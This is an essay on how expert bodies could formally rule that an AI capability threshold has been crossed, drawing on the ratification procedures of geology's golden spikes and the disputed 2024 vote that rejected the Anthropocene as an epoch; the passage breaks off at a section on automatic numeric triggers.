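# How expert bodies should formally decide that an AI capability threshold has been crossed

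## What a formal declaration is and how geologists make one

A formal declaration is a ruling, by a body with the authority to make it, that a stated condition now holds. The ruling depends on a criterion for recognising the condition. The condition may exist for years before anyone agrees on how to recognise it, and the ruling may turn out to be wrong.

In artificial intelligence (AI), such rulings are needed to decide whether a capability threshold has been crossed. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that legislators, a company or the parties to a contract fix in advance, so that crossing it triggers a duty or response, such as tighter security or a pause in sales. Some thresholds concern a single dangerous skill, and others concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive ability. Different bodies define AGI differently,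 so two of them could agree about everything a system can do and still reach opposite rulings on whether it is AGI.

Suppose a law requires developers to lock down any model that can break into well-defended payment systems without human help. The law's test is whether the model can break into at least ten of twenty purpose-built systems in one day, and a panel of experts at an agency makes the final decision. A model has the ability when it finishes training in March. Testers get the evidence in June, when the model breaks into eleven systems, but the developer's duty begins only in September, when the panel votes that the model has crossed the threshold. The panel is the deciding body, whose ruling counts as the declaration. The ten break-ins are the marker, the observable sign chosen to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

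The panel can raise a false alarm, by declaring a crossing that has not happened, or miss a crossing that has. It might raise a false alarm if solutions to several of the test systems had leaked into the training data and the model could not have broken into anything new. It might miss a crossing if the testers used poor tools and counted seven successes, when a better-equipped attacker would have got fifteen out of the same model.

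There is often no settled answer to who should rule that an AI capability threshold has been crossed, or by what procedure. Geologists have had written procedures for their own rulings for decades, and they face a problem that an AI panel would also face: how to get one usable answer from experts who disagree. The comparison is loose, since a geological boundary lies in the past, making it official gives hardly anyone a new duty, and a ten-year wait does little harm.

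### What geologists rule on

Geologists divide Earth's history into nested units, which from longest to shortest are eons, eras, periods, epochs and ages. Each unit of time has a corresponding unit of rock, so the layers formed during an epoch make up a series, and those formed during an age make up a stage. The International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS), a body of specialists in layered rock, publishes the official chart. It defines the base of a stage with a Global Boundary Stratotype Section and Point (GSSP), commonly called a golden spike, which is an agreed point in one body of rock or sediment. The top of a stage needs no spike of its own because it is the base of the next stage.

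The International Commission on Stratigraphy's *Global Boundary Stratotype Section and Points*, a register that goes back to 1977, lists the physical points that officially mark where stages begin. The Danian Stage, the first after the extinction of the dinosaurs, begins at a reddish layer at the foot of a bed of dark clay near El Kef in Tunisia. The Northgrippian begins 1,228.67 metres down an ice core from Greenland. For some stages, including the Olenekian and the Anisian in the Triassic, the register still lists only candidate points.

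### From working group to ratification

A proposal for a new point passes through four bodies. The International Commission on Stratigraphy's *Statutes 2017* (2017) sets the rules on membership and voting. Geologists also use technical guidelines from 1996, which *The Standard Auxiliary Boundary Stratotype* (Head, Aubry and colleagues, 2023) treats as the fundamental authority on how to define a boundary.

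A working group begins the process by looking for suitable sections of rock, studying them in the field and drafting the proposal. It has a single task and at most forty members. It gets four years, which its parent body can extend to eight. If the task is still unfinished, the chair of the parent subcommission may dissolve the group and convene it again, so the work can continue beyond eight years.

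A subcommission sits above the working group and is usually responsible for one stretch of time, such as the Silurian or the Jurassic. Its voters are its officers and up to twenty other members, who should together cover different regions and methods. The officers choose new members after consulting the existing ones, and the ICS executive confirms the choice. The subcommission may consider rival proposals, but it sends at most one to the next level.

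Next, the full ICS votes. *Annual Report 2023* (Harper and Gibbard, 2023) lists three voting executive officers and seventeen subcommission chairs, for a total of twenty votes. Each chair leads a different subcommission, so most voters work on a different part of the geological record from the one in question. They can judge whether a proposal meets the general standard, but they must rely heavily on the specialists below them for the details of the fossils.

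The last step is ratification, in which a higher body approves a lower body's decision. The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS), the parent organisation of the ICS, ratifies new points by a majority of its Executive Committee. A point has no official standing until it is ratified, even if it has won every earlier vote.

### The voting rules

Under the Statutes, a motion in a working group, a subcommission or the full commission needs a supermajority of 60% of the delivered votes. It also needs a quorum of 60% of eligible members voting, and if too few vote, the body holds a second round. Members have thirty calendar days to return their ballots by post or email, and they may vote yes, no or abstain. Read literally, the rule counts a submitted abstention as a delivered vote, so abstaining would hurt a motion as much as voting no.

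Because the two percentages multiply, eight members can decide for a body of twenty. Twelve ballots make a quorum, and eight yes-votes among those twelve carry the motion (seven would be 58%). That is a low minimum for a rule that sounds demanding, though it used to be lower. *Guidelines and Statutes of the International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS)* (Cowie, Ziegler and colleagues, 1986) set the quorum at 35%. Ten years later, the International Subcommission on Stratigraphic Classification (ISSC) told its members in a circular that the ICS leadership proposed to stop counting unreturned ballots as votes in favour.

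Members must finish discussing the proposal before the ballots go out. After that, nobody may send voting members anything intended to influence them, including arguments and copies of completed ballots. A member who does so loses their vote and is reprimanded. The rule ensures that everyone votes on the same arguments, and it keeps early votes from swaying later ones. The drawback is that a member who spots an error after the ballots go out may not warn the others in writing.

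Voting members serve four-year terms and can have two extensions, for a maximum of twelve years. The ICS enforces this limit. In March 2024 it rejected the International Subcommission on Silurian Stratigraphy's proposed list of voters for 2024 to 2028 because five of the people on it had already served twelve years or more, according to the subcommission's *Silurian Times* (2024).

None of these voters represents a country or an institution. Cowie and colleagues wanted members to vote as individual scientists, and borrowed an argument from the geologist McLaren, who had written about an earlier boundary committee. McLaren argued that delegates who arrive with instructions cannot change their minds, which leaves a committee no way to reach agreement. Cowie and colleagues acknowledged that voting as individuals does not remove bias. They conceded that members cannot shed their origins and loyalties,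 and added that this was as it should be.

### An ordinary ballot

*Subseries/Subepochs approved as a formal rank in the International Stratigraphic Guide* (Aubry, Head and colleagues, 2020) describes a vote on whether the next edition of the guide, an advisory handbook, should list the subseries, a rank just below the series, among the formal units. The IUGS had already ratified three subseries in 2018, the Lower, Middle and Upper Holocene. Specialists in the Quaternary, the most recent period, had welcomed the rank. Those who work on the older Paleogene had resisted it, and some Neogene specialists shared their doubts.

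The proposal went to the nineteen voting members of the classification subcommission on 5 September 2019. After six weeks of discussion, ballots went out on 18 October, and voting closed on 16 November. Fourteen members voted, which met the quorum of twelve. The motion passed with ten votes in favour (71%) and four against.

It passed with one vote to spare. Nine in favour out of fourteen would have been 64%, still enough, but eight would have been 57%, which is too few. The votes against also counted towards the quorum. If the four opponents had not returned their ballots, only ten would have come back, the vote would have failed for lack of a quorum, and the secretary would have had to organise a second round.

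The choice of denominator matters even more. The Statutes count delivered votes, but the International Commission on Stratigraphy's current summary of how a point wins approval describes the requirement as more than 60% of the voting membership. The subseries motion received votes from ten of nineteen members, or 52.6%, so it would have failed under that wording. The motion stands because the Statutes are the governing text, but an official body has two versions of its central rule that lead to opposite results for this motion. Aubry and colleagues also confuse the percentages in their conclusion, where they give the turnout, 73.68%, as the size of the majority.

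Votes on boundaries are often far more lopsided. The Subcommission on Permian Stratigraphy (2023) approved a revised base for the Wuchiapingian Stage by 17 votes to 2 in a ballot held from 15 March to 16 April 2023, and the IUGS ratified it on 24 July. Harper and Gibbard report that the vote on the base of the Langhian Stage that year was unanimous in the subcommission, the ICS and the IUGS Executive Committee. These results fit a procedure in which working groups do most of the arguing years before the vote, though a few cases cannot establish a pattern.

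### What a proposal must show

Since May 2025 the ICS has offered proposers a template. *Guidelines and proforma for a GSSP/GSSA proposal to the ICS*, by Coe, Erba and Henderson, sets it out heading by heading and gives the expected length of a proposal as around 20,000 words. The proposal opens with the exact wording of each motion the working group and the subcommission voted on, and the number of votes for, against and abstaining, so that people at the next level can see how divided their colleagues were.

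The scientific core is the choice of a primary marker. This is one observable change in the rock that pins down the level, such as the first appearance of a fossil species, a shift in chemistry or a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field. Coe and colleagues want the marker that is most reliable and reproducible at the chosen section, and they warn proposers that its scientific merits must outweigh specialist favouritism and historical preference. (Somebody who has spent thirty years on ammonites will tend to think that ammonites make good boundaries.)

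The proposers must also report secondary markers, meaning other signals close to the same level, because the primary marker will be absent from many parts of the world. They have to go through a standard list of methods: other fossil groups, isotopes, magnetism, sedimentary cycles and radioactive dating. If they could not apply a method, they have to explain why. A boundary that geologists can recognise in only one region is of little use elsewhere, so the proposal must show how far from the site they can follow each signal. Coe and colleagues expect this to cover more than one region.

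The section of rock itself should have formed without interruption across the boundary, because a gap in the layers is a gap in time, and a species that seems to appear suddenly may have arisen during the gap. The exposure must be thick enough for future sampling, and later folding or heating should not have disturbed it. Ideally it contains minerals that laboratories can date. Proposers also have to address who owns the land, whether its protection is permanent, and whether researchers of every nationality can visit free of charge and examine the stored samples, so that anyone who doubts the ruling can check it.

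Finally, Coe and colleagues ask for uncertainties and alternative interpretations. No candidate scores well on everything, so voters choose the best section available, as the rules allow. In 1986 Cowie and colleagues thought it very unlikely that every chosen point would meet every ideal requirement, and they wanted stratigraphy to stay practical.

A comparable dossier for an AI threshold would presumably name one deciding test, report other tests of the same ability, explain which methods the testers left out, and give outsiders enough access to repeat the work. Access would be the hard part because a developer can alter or withdraw a model, whereas a cliff in a nature reserve stays in place.

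### Why a point and not a description

Geologists gave up on defining boundaries in words, such as "the Aeronian begins when a certain species appears", because the words do not pick out one moment. A species evolves in one place and takes time to spread, so its oldest fossils in Wales and in China may differ in age. Collectors may later find it in lower rocks, or a specialist may decide that the specimens belong to a different species. Cowie and colleagues warned that even a single rock layer can be older at one end than at the other. A single point in a single section marks one instant, and geologists elsewhere then argue about which level in their own rocks matches it.

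The point defines the boundary, and the marker helps people find it. Head and colleagues give the example of the Ordovician Period, which begins at a level 101.8 metres up a section at Green Point in Newfoundland. The geologists who chose that level believed it was where a certain conodont, a small tooth-like fossil, first occurred. Other researchers later reassigned the specimens there to a different species. A third team rejected the reassignment, and one of its members then pointed out that the original species had already been recorded lower down. Head and colleagues consider the point problematic whoever is right about the species. Discoveries about the marker can give the ICS and the IUGS a reason to move the boundary, but the Ordovician still begins at 101.8 metres and will until they decide otherwise.

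Cowie and colleagues used an older distinction, due to the geologist Harland, to explain why geologists can reasonably define a boundary by vote. Some scientific questions are about nature, and their answers are judged by whether they are true. Others are about the conventions people use to describe nature, and their answers are judged by whether they follow the rules and are useful. Cowie and colleagues placed the definition of a boundary in the second group, so geologists can vote on which level to call the base of the Ordovician, though they cannot settle when a species evolved that way.

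The analogy with AI needs the most care here. Choosing a capability threshold is a matter of convention, so a committee can settle it by vote, much as geologists do. But whether a particular model has crossed the threshold is a factual question, and a majority can be wrong about it. The invented panel at the beginning votes on a question of this second kind. Geologists also have to judge some facts, such as whether the rock is continuous and whether the signal appears on other continents, and they got this wrong with the Silurian.

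### How geologists revise a ruling

Once the IUGS has ratified a point, nobody may propose changing it for ten years. The International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS) says this is to keep the time scale stable. Under the earlier guidelines of 1986, moving a point required the support of 60% of the voting members of the responsible body and then a simple majority of the ICS's own voting members. The reasoning behind both rules is that a slightly imperfect boundary that everyone uses is better than a series of improved ones.

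Any such protection had expired for the base of the Aeronian, a stage of the Silurian a little over 400 million years old. In the 1980s, geologists placed this boundary in the side of a forestry track at Trefawr in Wales. *Formal proposal for a new Global Boundary Stratotype Section and Point (GSSP)* (Štorch, Manda and colleagues, 2023) lists the problems with that section. The boundary was supposed to coincide with the arrival of a group of graptolites, extinct colonial animals that drifted in the sea, and above all of the species *Demirastrites triangulatus*. That species does not occur in the Welsh section. The evidence for the boundary was a single find of another graptolite, which researchers have recorded outside Britain only on the Danish island of Bornholm. Later work showed that this second species lived some way into the *triangulatus* interval, so the official base of the stage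 lay above the level that geologists around the world were using in practice. The nearest evidence of the preceding interval was eighteen metres further down.

One critic had called the section inadequate as early as 1988. The Silurian subcommission visited it in 2011 and decided unanimously to look for replacements for it and other weak boundary points. In 2023 its working group proposed two candidates, Rheidol Gorge, also in Wales, and Hlásná Třebaň, near Prague. The case for the Czech site rested on about 5,000 graptolite specimens from 65 species, which the team had collected at ten-centimetre intervals, narrowing to five near the boundary. The site also shows a small shift in carbon isotopes that geologists can match in North America, the Baltic region and southern China. The proposers kept *D. triangulatus* as the marker for stability and put the new point where it first appears, 1.38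 metres above the base of the black shale.

The subcommission chose the Czech section on 16 October 2023, and the ICS approved it on 29 December. Finney (2024), as secretary general of the IUGS, announced unanimous ratification on 24 January. The final vote came a hundred days after the subcommission's. The scientific work before the votes took almost ten years, according to the Czech Geological Survey's *A new Global Stratotype Section and Point (GSSP) in the Paleozoic*. Before that work began, 23 years passed between the first published criticism and the decision to look for a better site.

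Petr Štorch, the lead author of the winning proposal, also chaired the subcommission that chose it, and Michael Melchin, who led the Welsh proposal, also co-authored the Czech one. These overlaps are a little uncomfortable, though nothing suggests that anyone behaved badly, and in a specialism this small it would be hard to find competent voters with no stake in the result. But the voting rules in the Statutes don't require proposers to stand aside, and an AI panel ruling on a company's product would almost certainly need such a rule.

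The IUGS replaced the base of the next stage, the Telychian, at the same time as the Aeronian's, also because the original ruling was factually wrong. *The replacement Global Stratotype Section and Point (GSSP) of the Telychian Stage* explains that the old quarry section in Wales lies in a jumbled mass of sediment, so its layers were never the continuous sequence that a boundary needs.

A ruling can also fail because the people it is for decline to use it. In 1985 the IUGS ratified a point at Vrica in southern Italy, about 1.8 million years old, as the base of the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. Eleven years later the ISSC reported that some specialists were ignoring it and starting the epoch at a magnetic reversal about 2.5 million years ago. The IUGS leadership suggested a special committee with three members from the ICS, three from the International Quaternary Association, and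 a neutral chair. The ICS leadership objected that this contradicted the accepted procedure and bypassed an existing working group. In 2009 the IUGS ratified a different point, in Sicily and close to the reversal, as the base of both the Pleistocene and the Quaternary. This made the Pleistocene almost 800,000 years longer, and the point at Vrica now marks the base of a lesser unit, the Calabrian Stage.

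## The Anthropocene proposal, its rejection and the dispute over the vote

In 2009, the year the IUGS moved the start of the Pleistocene, geologists began to consider officially whether the next epoch, the Holocene, had ended. The Holocene began 11,700 years ago as the last great glaciers retreated. Around 2000, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer had suggested that people had changed the planet enough to end it, and they called the new interval the Anthropocene. The philosopher of science José Luis Granados Mateo explains in Mapping Ignorance's *The scientific life of Anthropocene beyond stratigraphy* (2026) that the idea began as a diagnosis of the whole Earth system. The search for a matching layer of sediment came later.

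The Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, which is responsible for the geological time scale of the last 2.58 million years, set up the Anthropocene Working Group to consider whether the Anthropocene should be a formal unit of that scale. In March 2024 the subcommission rejected the group's proposal by a wide margin, and the subcommission's chair promptly called the vote void. The rejection still stands, although an ethics report on how it came about remains unpublished.

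### Fifteen years of preparation

According to IUGS's *The Anthropocene* (2024), the union's official account, Philip Gibbard, who then chaired the subcommission and later voted against the proposal, initiated the working group. The group had to determine whether the traces of human activity in recent sediment justified a new unit of geological time and, if so, at what rank. Jan Zalasiewicz led it first, followed by Colin Waters. It began as a small team of geoscientists and grew to more than thirty members, including archaeologists, geographers and lawyers.

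In *Anthropocene angst*, the legal scholar Damianos (2025) describes four years of observing the group. For nine years it had no money for its own fieldwork. No natural-science funder supported it, and in 2018 the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, a cultural centre in Berlin, gave it one million euros for drilling. Until then, members mostly studied earlier successful proposals for precedents.

In 2019 the group voted by a supermajority to seek a formal unit starting in the mid-twentieth century. That was the start of the "Great Acceleration", the steep post-war rise in population, energy use and greenhouse gas emissions. The group chose plutonium from nuclear weapons tests as its primary marker. Fallout spread plutonium around the world, and it is otherwise extremely rare in the rock record. Members often compared it with the iridium scattered over the Earth's surface by the meteorite that wiped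 out the dinosaurs.

The Anthropocene Working Group picked Crawford Lake in Ontario for the golden spike because its sediment settles in yearly layers that researchers can count. Plutonium starts to rise clearly in the 1952 layer.

By then the group's relations with its parent bodies were poor. In 2018 the leaders of the ICS, worried that no proposal had appeared, had asked the group to focus on producing one, and only its geoscientist members were to vote on it. In July 2023 the group announced its choice of lake at a hotel fifteen minutes' walk from the ICS's congress in Lille, with camera crews present and a live stream to Berlin. No higher body had yet considered the site. Damianos, who was there, says an organiser of the congress responded at the closing ceremony with a slide of a red MAGA cap (for "Make the Anthropocene great again") and a French proverb about putting the plough before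 the oxen.

### The ballot

The subcommission received the proposal on 1 November 2023, according to the International Commission on Stratigraphy's *Annual Report 2024* (2024). The group wanted to end the Holocene and begin an Anthropocene Epoch, with a single age called the Crawfordian after the lake. It also put forward three auxiliary sites and eight reference sections, to show that geologists could find the boundary elsewhere.

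Zalasiewicz now chaired the subcommission, and Martin Head, another member of the working group, was its second vice-chair. Both took part in the discussion, but IUGS reports that they stepped back from running the ballot because of a possible conflict of interest. That left the first vice-chair, Liping Zhou, and the secretary, Adele Bertini, in charge. The plan was thirty days of discussion followed by thirty days of voting. When Zalasiewicz and Head objected that this was too short, Zhou and Bertini extended the discussion to the end of January. Voting opened in early February, over further objections, and closed on 4 March.

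By the IUGS count, four members voted in favour, twelve voted against and three abstained, while three others, including Zalasiewicz and Head, did not vote. Press accounts give two abstentions, including the first account, Zhong's *Are We in the ‘Anthropocene,’ the Human Age?* (New York Times, 2024). Damianos, who quotes the internal ballot receipt, also gives two. Gibbard's remark that 66% had rejected the proposal, reported in ABC 17 News' *Proposal to mark a new chapter in Earth’s history rejected, scientists say*, also fits eighteen ballots better than nineteen. The proposal failed on either count, since it needed 60% of the delivered votes and got 21% or 22%.

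The ICS executive recognised the vote as valid and asked the chairs of the seventeen subcommissions to support that decision. Fifteen did, one abstained, and one had a conflict of interest (presumably Zalasiewicz, as the Quaternary chair). The chairs considered only whether the vote should stand, so the full commission never voted on the Anthropocene itself. The IUGS confirmed the outcome on 20 March and issued a joint statement with the ICS on 26 March.

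### The case for an epoch

The plutonium is a very good marker. Unlike the single fossil used for the old Welsh boundary, it appears across both hemispheres, and the Crawford Lake layers date it to a particular year. The working group also had many secondary markers, including plastics, industrial ash, concrete and metal pollution. Turner and Waters argue from this evidence in *Unprecedented planetary change in a human lifetime?* that the planet's workings changed abruptly and globally enough to end the Holocene.

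The voters disputed little of this. The group had asked for time to add more results from the fifteen centimetres of lake sediment at issue, and the subcommission's members replied that the evidence was already clear. Several told Damianos that the proposal was scientifically sound.

Supporters also had to show that the layer marks a change big enough to deserve an epoch. They argued that the Earth had entered a new state, with many of its measurable properties outside their Holocene range. On this view, 1952 is a convenient point at which to mark a change that the Great Acceleration had already caused.

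After the vote, Alasdair Skelton and Kevin Noone argued that the criteria used against the Anthropocene could also disqualify the Holocene and several other epochs (their article is summarised in Stockholm University's *The case for the Anthropocene Epoch is stronger*, 2025). The Anthropocene was 72 years old at the time of the vote, about 160 times shorter than the Holocene. But the Holocene is itself about 220 times shorter than the Pleistocene, so geologists had already accepted a drop in scale of that size, which supports Skelton and Noone's argument. The comparison can't settle the matter, because someone who finds the Anthropocene too short could answer that the Holocene is a historical exception, kept because everybody uses it, and that there shouldn't be another.

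### The case against, and the "event"

The most common objection was still that the proposed epoch was too short. Most epochs last millions of years, and some voters told Damianos that the new one might be shorter than the margin of error on the dates of older units. Renato de Almeida, a sedimentary geologist in São Paulo, told Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that epochs are usually marked by major changes in life, such as extinctions, and that the animals and plants of the Holocene are still here. Geologists cannot yet tell from sediment whether the 1950s began a long new interval or a brief disturbance, because that depends on what happens next. Gibbard told the magazine that geologists deal only with the past.

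Francine McCarthy, who helped lead the research at Crawford Lake, and her colleagues contest the objections about length and about predicting the future in a later commentary, covered in Eos' *Anthropocene deserves official recognition, some experts maintain*. Supporters can say that the shift out of the Holocene's range has already happened. That answers the objection about prediction fairly well, but it does less to justify ranking the Anthropocene as an epoch, because an epoch is supposed to be a large division of time and only the very beginning of this one is on record.

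Other opponents thought the proposed date too late. "Human impact goes much deeper into geological time," Mike Walker, a member of the subcommission, told Zhong. His colleague Jan Piotrowski asked how the first farmers, the Industrial Revolution and the colonisation of the Americas and Australia would fit with a start in the 1950s. The working group did not deny that people had changed nature before 1952, but it wanted a level that geologists could find everywhere. Early farming doesn't provide one, because it reached different regions thousands of years apart.

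Gibbard, Walker and their allies took that unevenness as a reason not to draw a line at all. They prefer to call the Anthropocene an event, a looser geological term for a major transformation. Examples include the Great Oxidation Event, which added oxygen to the atmosphere more than two billion years ago, and the rapid spread of marine life in the Ordovician. An event can begin at different times in different places and last a very long time. Events are not on the official chart, so no committee needs to approve them. After the vote, *The Anthropocene Is More Than a Time Interval* described informal recognition of an Anthropocene event as a chance to reset the definition.

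Head replied in Eos that the proposed event isn't strictly geological, since it includes social criteria, varies from region to region and is always open to reinterpretation. These are problems for scientists who need everyone to mean the same interval. They would be much worse in a law or contract, where someone has to know the day a duty begins. Any graded alternative to an AI capability threshold would have to overcome this difficulty.

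Few voters questioned the plutonium evidence, so the ruling was mostly about convention, specifically whether a good marker should define a new epoch. But the proposal combined the epoch and its single age, so a member who accepted the boundary but thought it didn't merit the rank of epoch could apparently express that only by voting no or abstaining. An AI panel could avoid this problem by voting separately on whether the evidence is sound and how to classify the result.

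### Motives

Critics suspected that the project was political long before the vote. Stanley Finney and Lucy Edwards raised the suspicion in the title of a 2016 article, *The "Anthropocene" epoch: Scientific decision or political statement?*, which Damianos cites as a leading example of the charge. Geologists normally find a change in the rocks and then name it, but in this case the name came first. Crutzen had been open about his purpose, writing in 2002 that scientists and engineers faced the task of guiding society towards sustainable management of the environment.

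The origin of an idea has no bearing on whether a lake contains plutonium, but it matters more when the question is whether to adopt a convention. People judge conventions by their usefulness, so stratigraphers could fairly ask whether the new unit would serve their own work or somebody else's campaign. However, a boundary isn't bad just because people had a good motive for wanting it.

Damianos thinks the proposal failed because of this kind of suspicion. In his account, other geologists saw the group as using the established tools of their science, such as fossils and precedents, to warn about the future. He writes that members courted journalists and seemed to want the public's verdict before the official one. Waters told an interviewer that rejecting the proposal would be almost like denying climate change. Voters who doubted only the unit's rank are unlikely to have welcomed that comparison.

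This reading is plausible, and Damianos observed much of the process firsthand, but the evidence is mixed. He watched the working group far more closely than he watched the voters, and in the weeks before the proposal arrived, the voters told him they were worried about the length of the unit. An ordinary technical objection and resentment of a publicity campaign would both have led to a no vote, and the ballots don't show which was the reason.

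### The procedural charges

On 6 March, Johnson (2024) published *Scientific Leaders* on the climate news site Hill Heat, including a report Zalasiewicz had written to his fellow members. Zalasiewicz asked the ICS to annul the vote on several grounds, some much stronger than others.

The chair first argued that he had the authority to stop the vote. The four officers had split evenly, with him and Head opposed to holding it and Zhou and Bertini in favour. He argued that the chair should then decide because the Statutes call the chair the leader of the subcommission. That is a weak basis for a casting vote. If he had also stepped back from running the ballot, as the IUGS maintains, it is hard to see how he could have kept the power to stop it.

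Zalasiewicz also complained that the discussion had been too short and too restricted. The officials have the stronger case on length. Members had the proposal for about three months instead of the usual thirty days, and the IUGS points out that its main ideas had been in print for years. The restrictions are more troubling. Zalasiewicz wrote that the working group had too little time to answer members' questions and could not revise its proposal afterwards. By his account, the ICS also told members to disregard the parts about auxiliary sites, which help show whether geologists could trace the boundary around the world. He added that several senior members had announced how they would vote before any real discussion.

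Zalasiewicz's most serious charge was that eleven of the sixteen members who took part had passed the twelve-year limit for voters, most of them by a good margin. In its statement, the IUGS vouched for the members' expertise and integrity and insisted that Zhou and Bertini had followed the rules, but it gave no figures on terms of office. Yet that same month, the ICS enforced the limit against the Silurian subcommission. Perhaps the ICS checks the limit only when it approves a list for a new term, and lets sitting members vote until their term ends. That would be a workable rule, but the officials should have stated it.

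As chair, Zalasiewicz shared responsibility for a list of voters that he later called invalid, and the ICS executive was judging a vote by people whose eligibility it was supposed to have checked. An AI panel should publish its list of eligible voters, and hear any challenges to it, before anyone knows the result.

The IUGS Geoethics Commission investigated how the proposal was handled and, according to Zalasiewicz, sent its report to the union's president, John Ludden, on 19 January 2024, about two weeks before voting began. By his account, the commission found that the working group had suffered from conflicts of interest, unreasonable restrictions and harsher standards than other groups faced. It recommended urgently suspending any vote, though it did not examine whether a vote would be valid. The IUGS Executive Committee considered the report in Nairobi on 26–28 February, when the ballot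 was nearly over, and decided largely not to act on it. Zalasiewicz asked for a freeze on 3 March and received the report on 5 March, after the result was out.

The IUGS left the report out of its public account. Outsiders know its contents only through people who think the vote was wrong, and who may have quoted the parts that suit them. Even so, if the reported dates are right, the union's president already had advice to stop the vote when it started, and the voters had not seen that advice.

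The complaint about double standards has some support from outside the report. Zalasiewicz and Head did not vote because they belonged to the group behind the proposal, and Damianos writes that they were forbidden to take part. Only months earlier, Petr Štorch had chaired the Silurian subcommission while it chose the site he had proposed. Gibbard and Walker voted on the Anthropocene although both had published papers in favour of calling it an event. Their co-author Finney was secretary general of the IUGS, which confirmed the result. It seems that public advocacy counted as a conflict of interest only when it favoured the proposal. In a small field it may be impossible to find experts with no published opinion, but a recusal rule should treat both camps alike.

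### What is left if the disputed ballots go

Zalasiewicz did not say how the eleven members had voted, so a recount can only give a range of results. It also needs some assumptions:

- The sixteen members he counted are those who voted yes or no, since twelve and four make sixteen.
- All eleven were over the limit and their ballots are void.
- The IUGS tally is correct, which gives the subcommission 22 members.
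- An abstention counts as a delivered vote, as the Statutes literally imply.

Five yes-or-no ballots remain valid. Only four members voted yes, so at least seven of the void ballots and at least one of the valid ones were noes. The five could split anywhere from four to one in favour to five to nil against. The result also depends on how many of the three abstainers were still eligible, which Zalasiewicz also did not say. The table counts all three non-voters as eligible, the assumption that makes a quorum hardest to reach.

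| Abstainers still eligible | Valid ballots | Share of all 22 members | Share of eligible members | Yes votes needed | Could the proposal pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 23% | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 | Yes, with three or four yes votes |
| 1 | 6 | 27% | 6 of 9 (67%) | 4 | Only if all four yes votes are valid |
| 2 | 7 | 32% | 7 of 10 (70%) | 5 | No |
| 3 | 8 | 36% | 8 of 11 (73%) | 5 | No |

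Zalasiewicz concluded that there had been no quorum. He is right if the quorum is 60% of all 22 members, because that requires fourteen ballots and at most eight are left. But the Statutes require 60% of eligible members. If the eleven had lost the right to vote, they should be left out of both the membership count and the ballot count, and then the quorum is met in every row of the table.

That result depends on the assumptions. If abstentions don't count as taking part, the quorum could fail, for instance with five voters out of eleven eligible members. If there were in fact only two abstentions and four non-voters, the last row drops out of the table and the first falls just short, at five of nine.

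Removing the eleven disputed ballots would most probably have left a smaller rejection or no valid vote at all. To win, the proposal would have needed at least three of its four supporters to be among the five remaining voters. If the eleven ballots were a random draw from the sixteen, the chance of that is about 6%, and the proposal would still have failed in some of those cases because of abstentions. The draw was not really random, since newer members may have leaned one way, but it would take a strong lean to make a win likely.

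Zalasiewicz asked only that the result be annulled and a new vote held once the subcommission had replaced the members who had served too long. If the proposal had won that vote, it would only have moved on to the full ICS, which Gibbard told Eos would probably have stopped it. The eligibility dispute therefore damages the ruling's legitimacy far more than it changes the likely outcome.

### After the ruling

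The working group ceased to exist after the vote because it had completed its task. Bertini became chair of the subcommission, with Zhou as vice-chair. A new proposal is allowed, but according to Zhong it would have to go through the whole process again. In May 2026, Mapping Ignorance's *What the Anthropocene rejection reveals about scientific cultures* noted that no attempt to reopen the question had gained traction within the ICS.

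The public often took the vote as a ruling on whether humans are changing the planet. The New York Times headline answered the question of whether we live in the human age with "Nope, Scientists Say." In the article, Erle Ellis, an environmental scientist and a sceptic about the epoch, explained that the vote was a narrow technical matter and had nothing to do with the evidence that people are changing the planet. The Nation (2024) told its readers that the decision did not mean all was well with the planet. Some academics also misread the vote. The University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision* expressed concern that the leading bodies of geology "negate evidence" of human impact. An opinion piece listed in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Despite Official Vote, the Evidence of the Anthropocene Is Clear* placed the rejection alongside the attacks on Darwin.

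Supporters of the proposal contributed to this confusion. After Waters compared a no vote to climate denial, people were likely to interpret a no vote as denial. People could similarly misread an AI panel's decision that a model had not crossed a threshold. The panel might mean only that the results fell short of a stated test, or that the testing was too weak to tell, but much of the public would think it meant the model is safe.

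The word is still widely used despite the rejection. IUGS and ICS themselves called it an invaluable descriptor of human impact in the statement that confirmed the decision. *What should the Anthropocene mean?* (Zalasiewicz, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes four main uses among different groups and argues that a transition dated to the mid-twentieth century remains useful without formal approval. Climate scientists also still use the term. *We Are in the Anthropocene* (Rockström, Martin and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the rejection and maps possible paths for the planet up to the year 3000. Some writers also still use it in the formal sense that was rejected. In September 2026, *Environmental change in the Anthropocene* (Tindall, 2026), a post by a senior editor of PLOS One, introduced the Anthropocene as "a geological epoch".

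Informal use does geologists little harm beyond some loss of precision. Almeida told Eos that people had used the Quaternary as a period for decades before its official approval in 2009. Informal use would be more serious for a threshold that triggers legal duties, because companies and regulators could not each keep using their own version.

The dispute over the vote resumed in the autumn of 2026. The Israeli science writer Avi Blizovsky (2026), drawing on a report by James Dinneen in *Nature*, describes two papers that *Nature Reviews Earth & Environment* published in September. In one, Zalasiewicz and his co-authors restated the evidence for an epoch, and in the other, Bertini and a colleague gave technical reasons for the rejection. On 1 October, Georg Schäfer, Jürgen Renn and two colleagues published *Science or Strategy?* in *Earth's Future*, calling for the release of the documents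 and an independent review. They say they have seen the ethics report and confirm that it contains a recommendation to suspend the voting immediately.

The Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *2026 News from the MPI of Geoanthropology* (2026) presents their paper as documenting procedural flaws, but Schäfer and Renn are not neutral observers, since they co-wrote an article with Zalasiewicz, Waters and Head in 2023. Their account of the ethics report therefore adds less to Zalasiewicz's than an independent account would. Publishing the report would solve this problem immediately.

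Finney told *Nature* that the responsible bodies had to make sure the procedures were followed, and that they had been. He thought the working group failed to persuade the voters because it had put its effort into getting media attention. But Bertini, who helped run the ballot, said she would accept an examination of the documents if it helped to preserve the value of the scientific work behind the proposal. As of early October 2026, the ethics report was still unpublished.

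## The view that a measured number should decide

The dispute over the Anthropocene vote was largely about who could still vote, who should have stood aside, and how much time they had for debate. An automatic trigger avoids these disputes because nobody votes. Duties begin when a measured number passes a threshold set in advance, whatever experts think of the particular model.

### Why let a number decide

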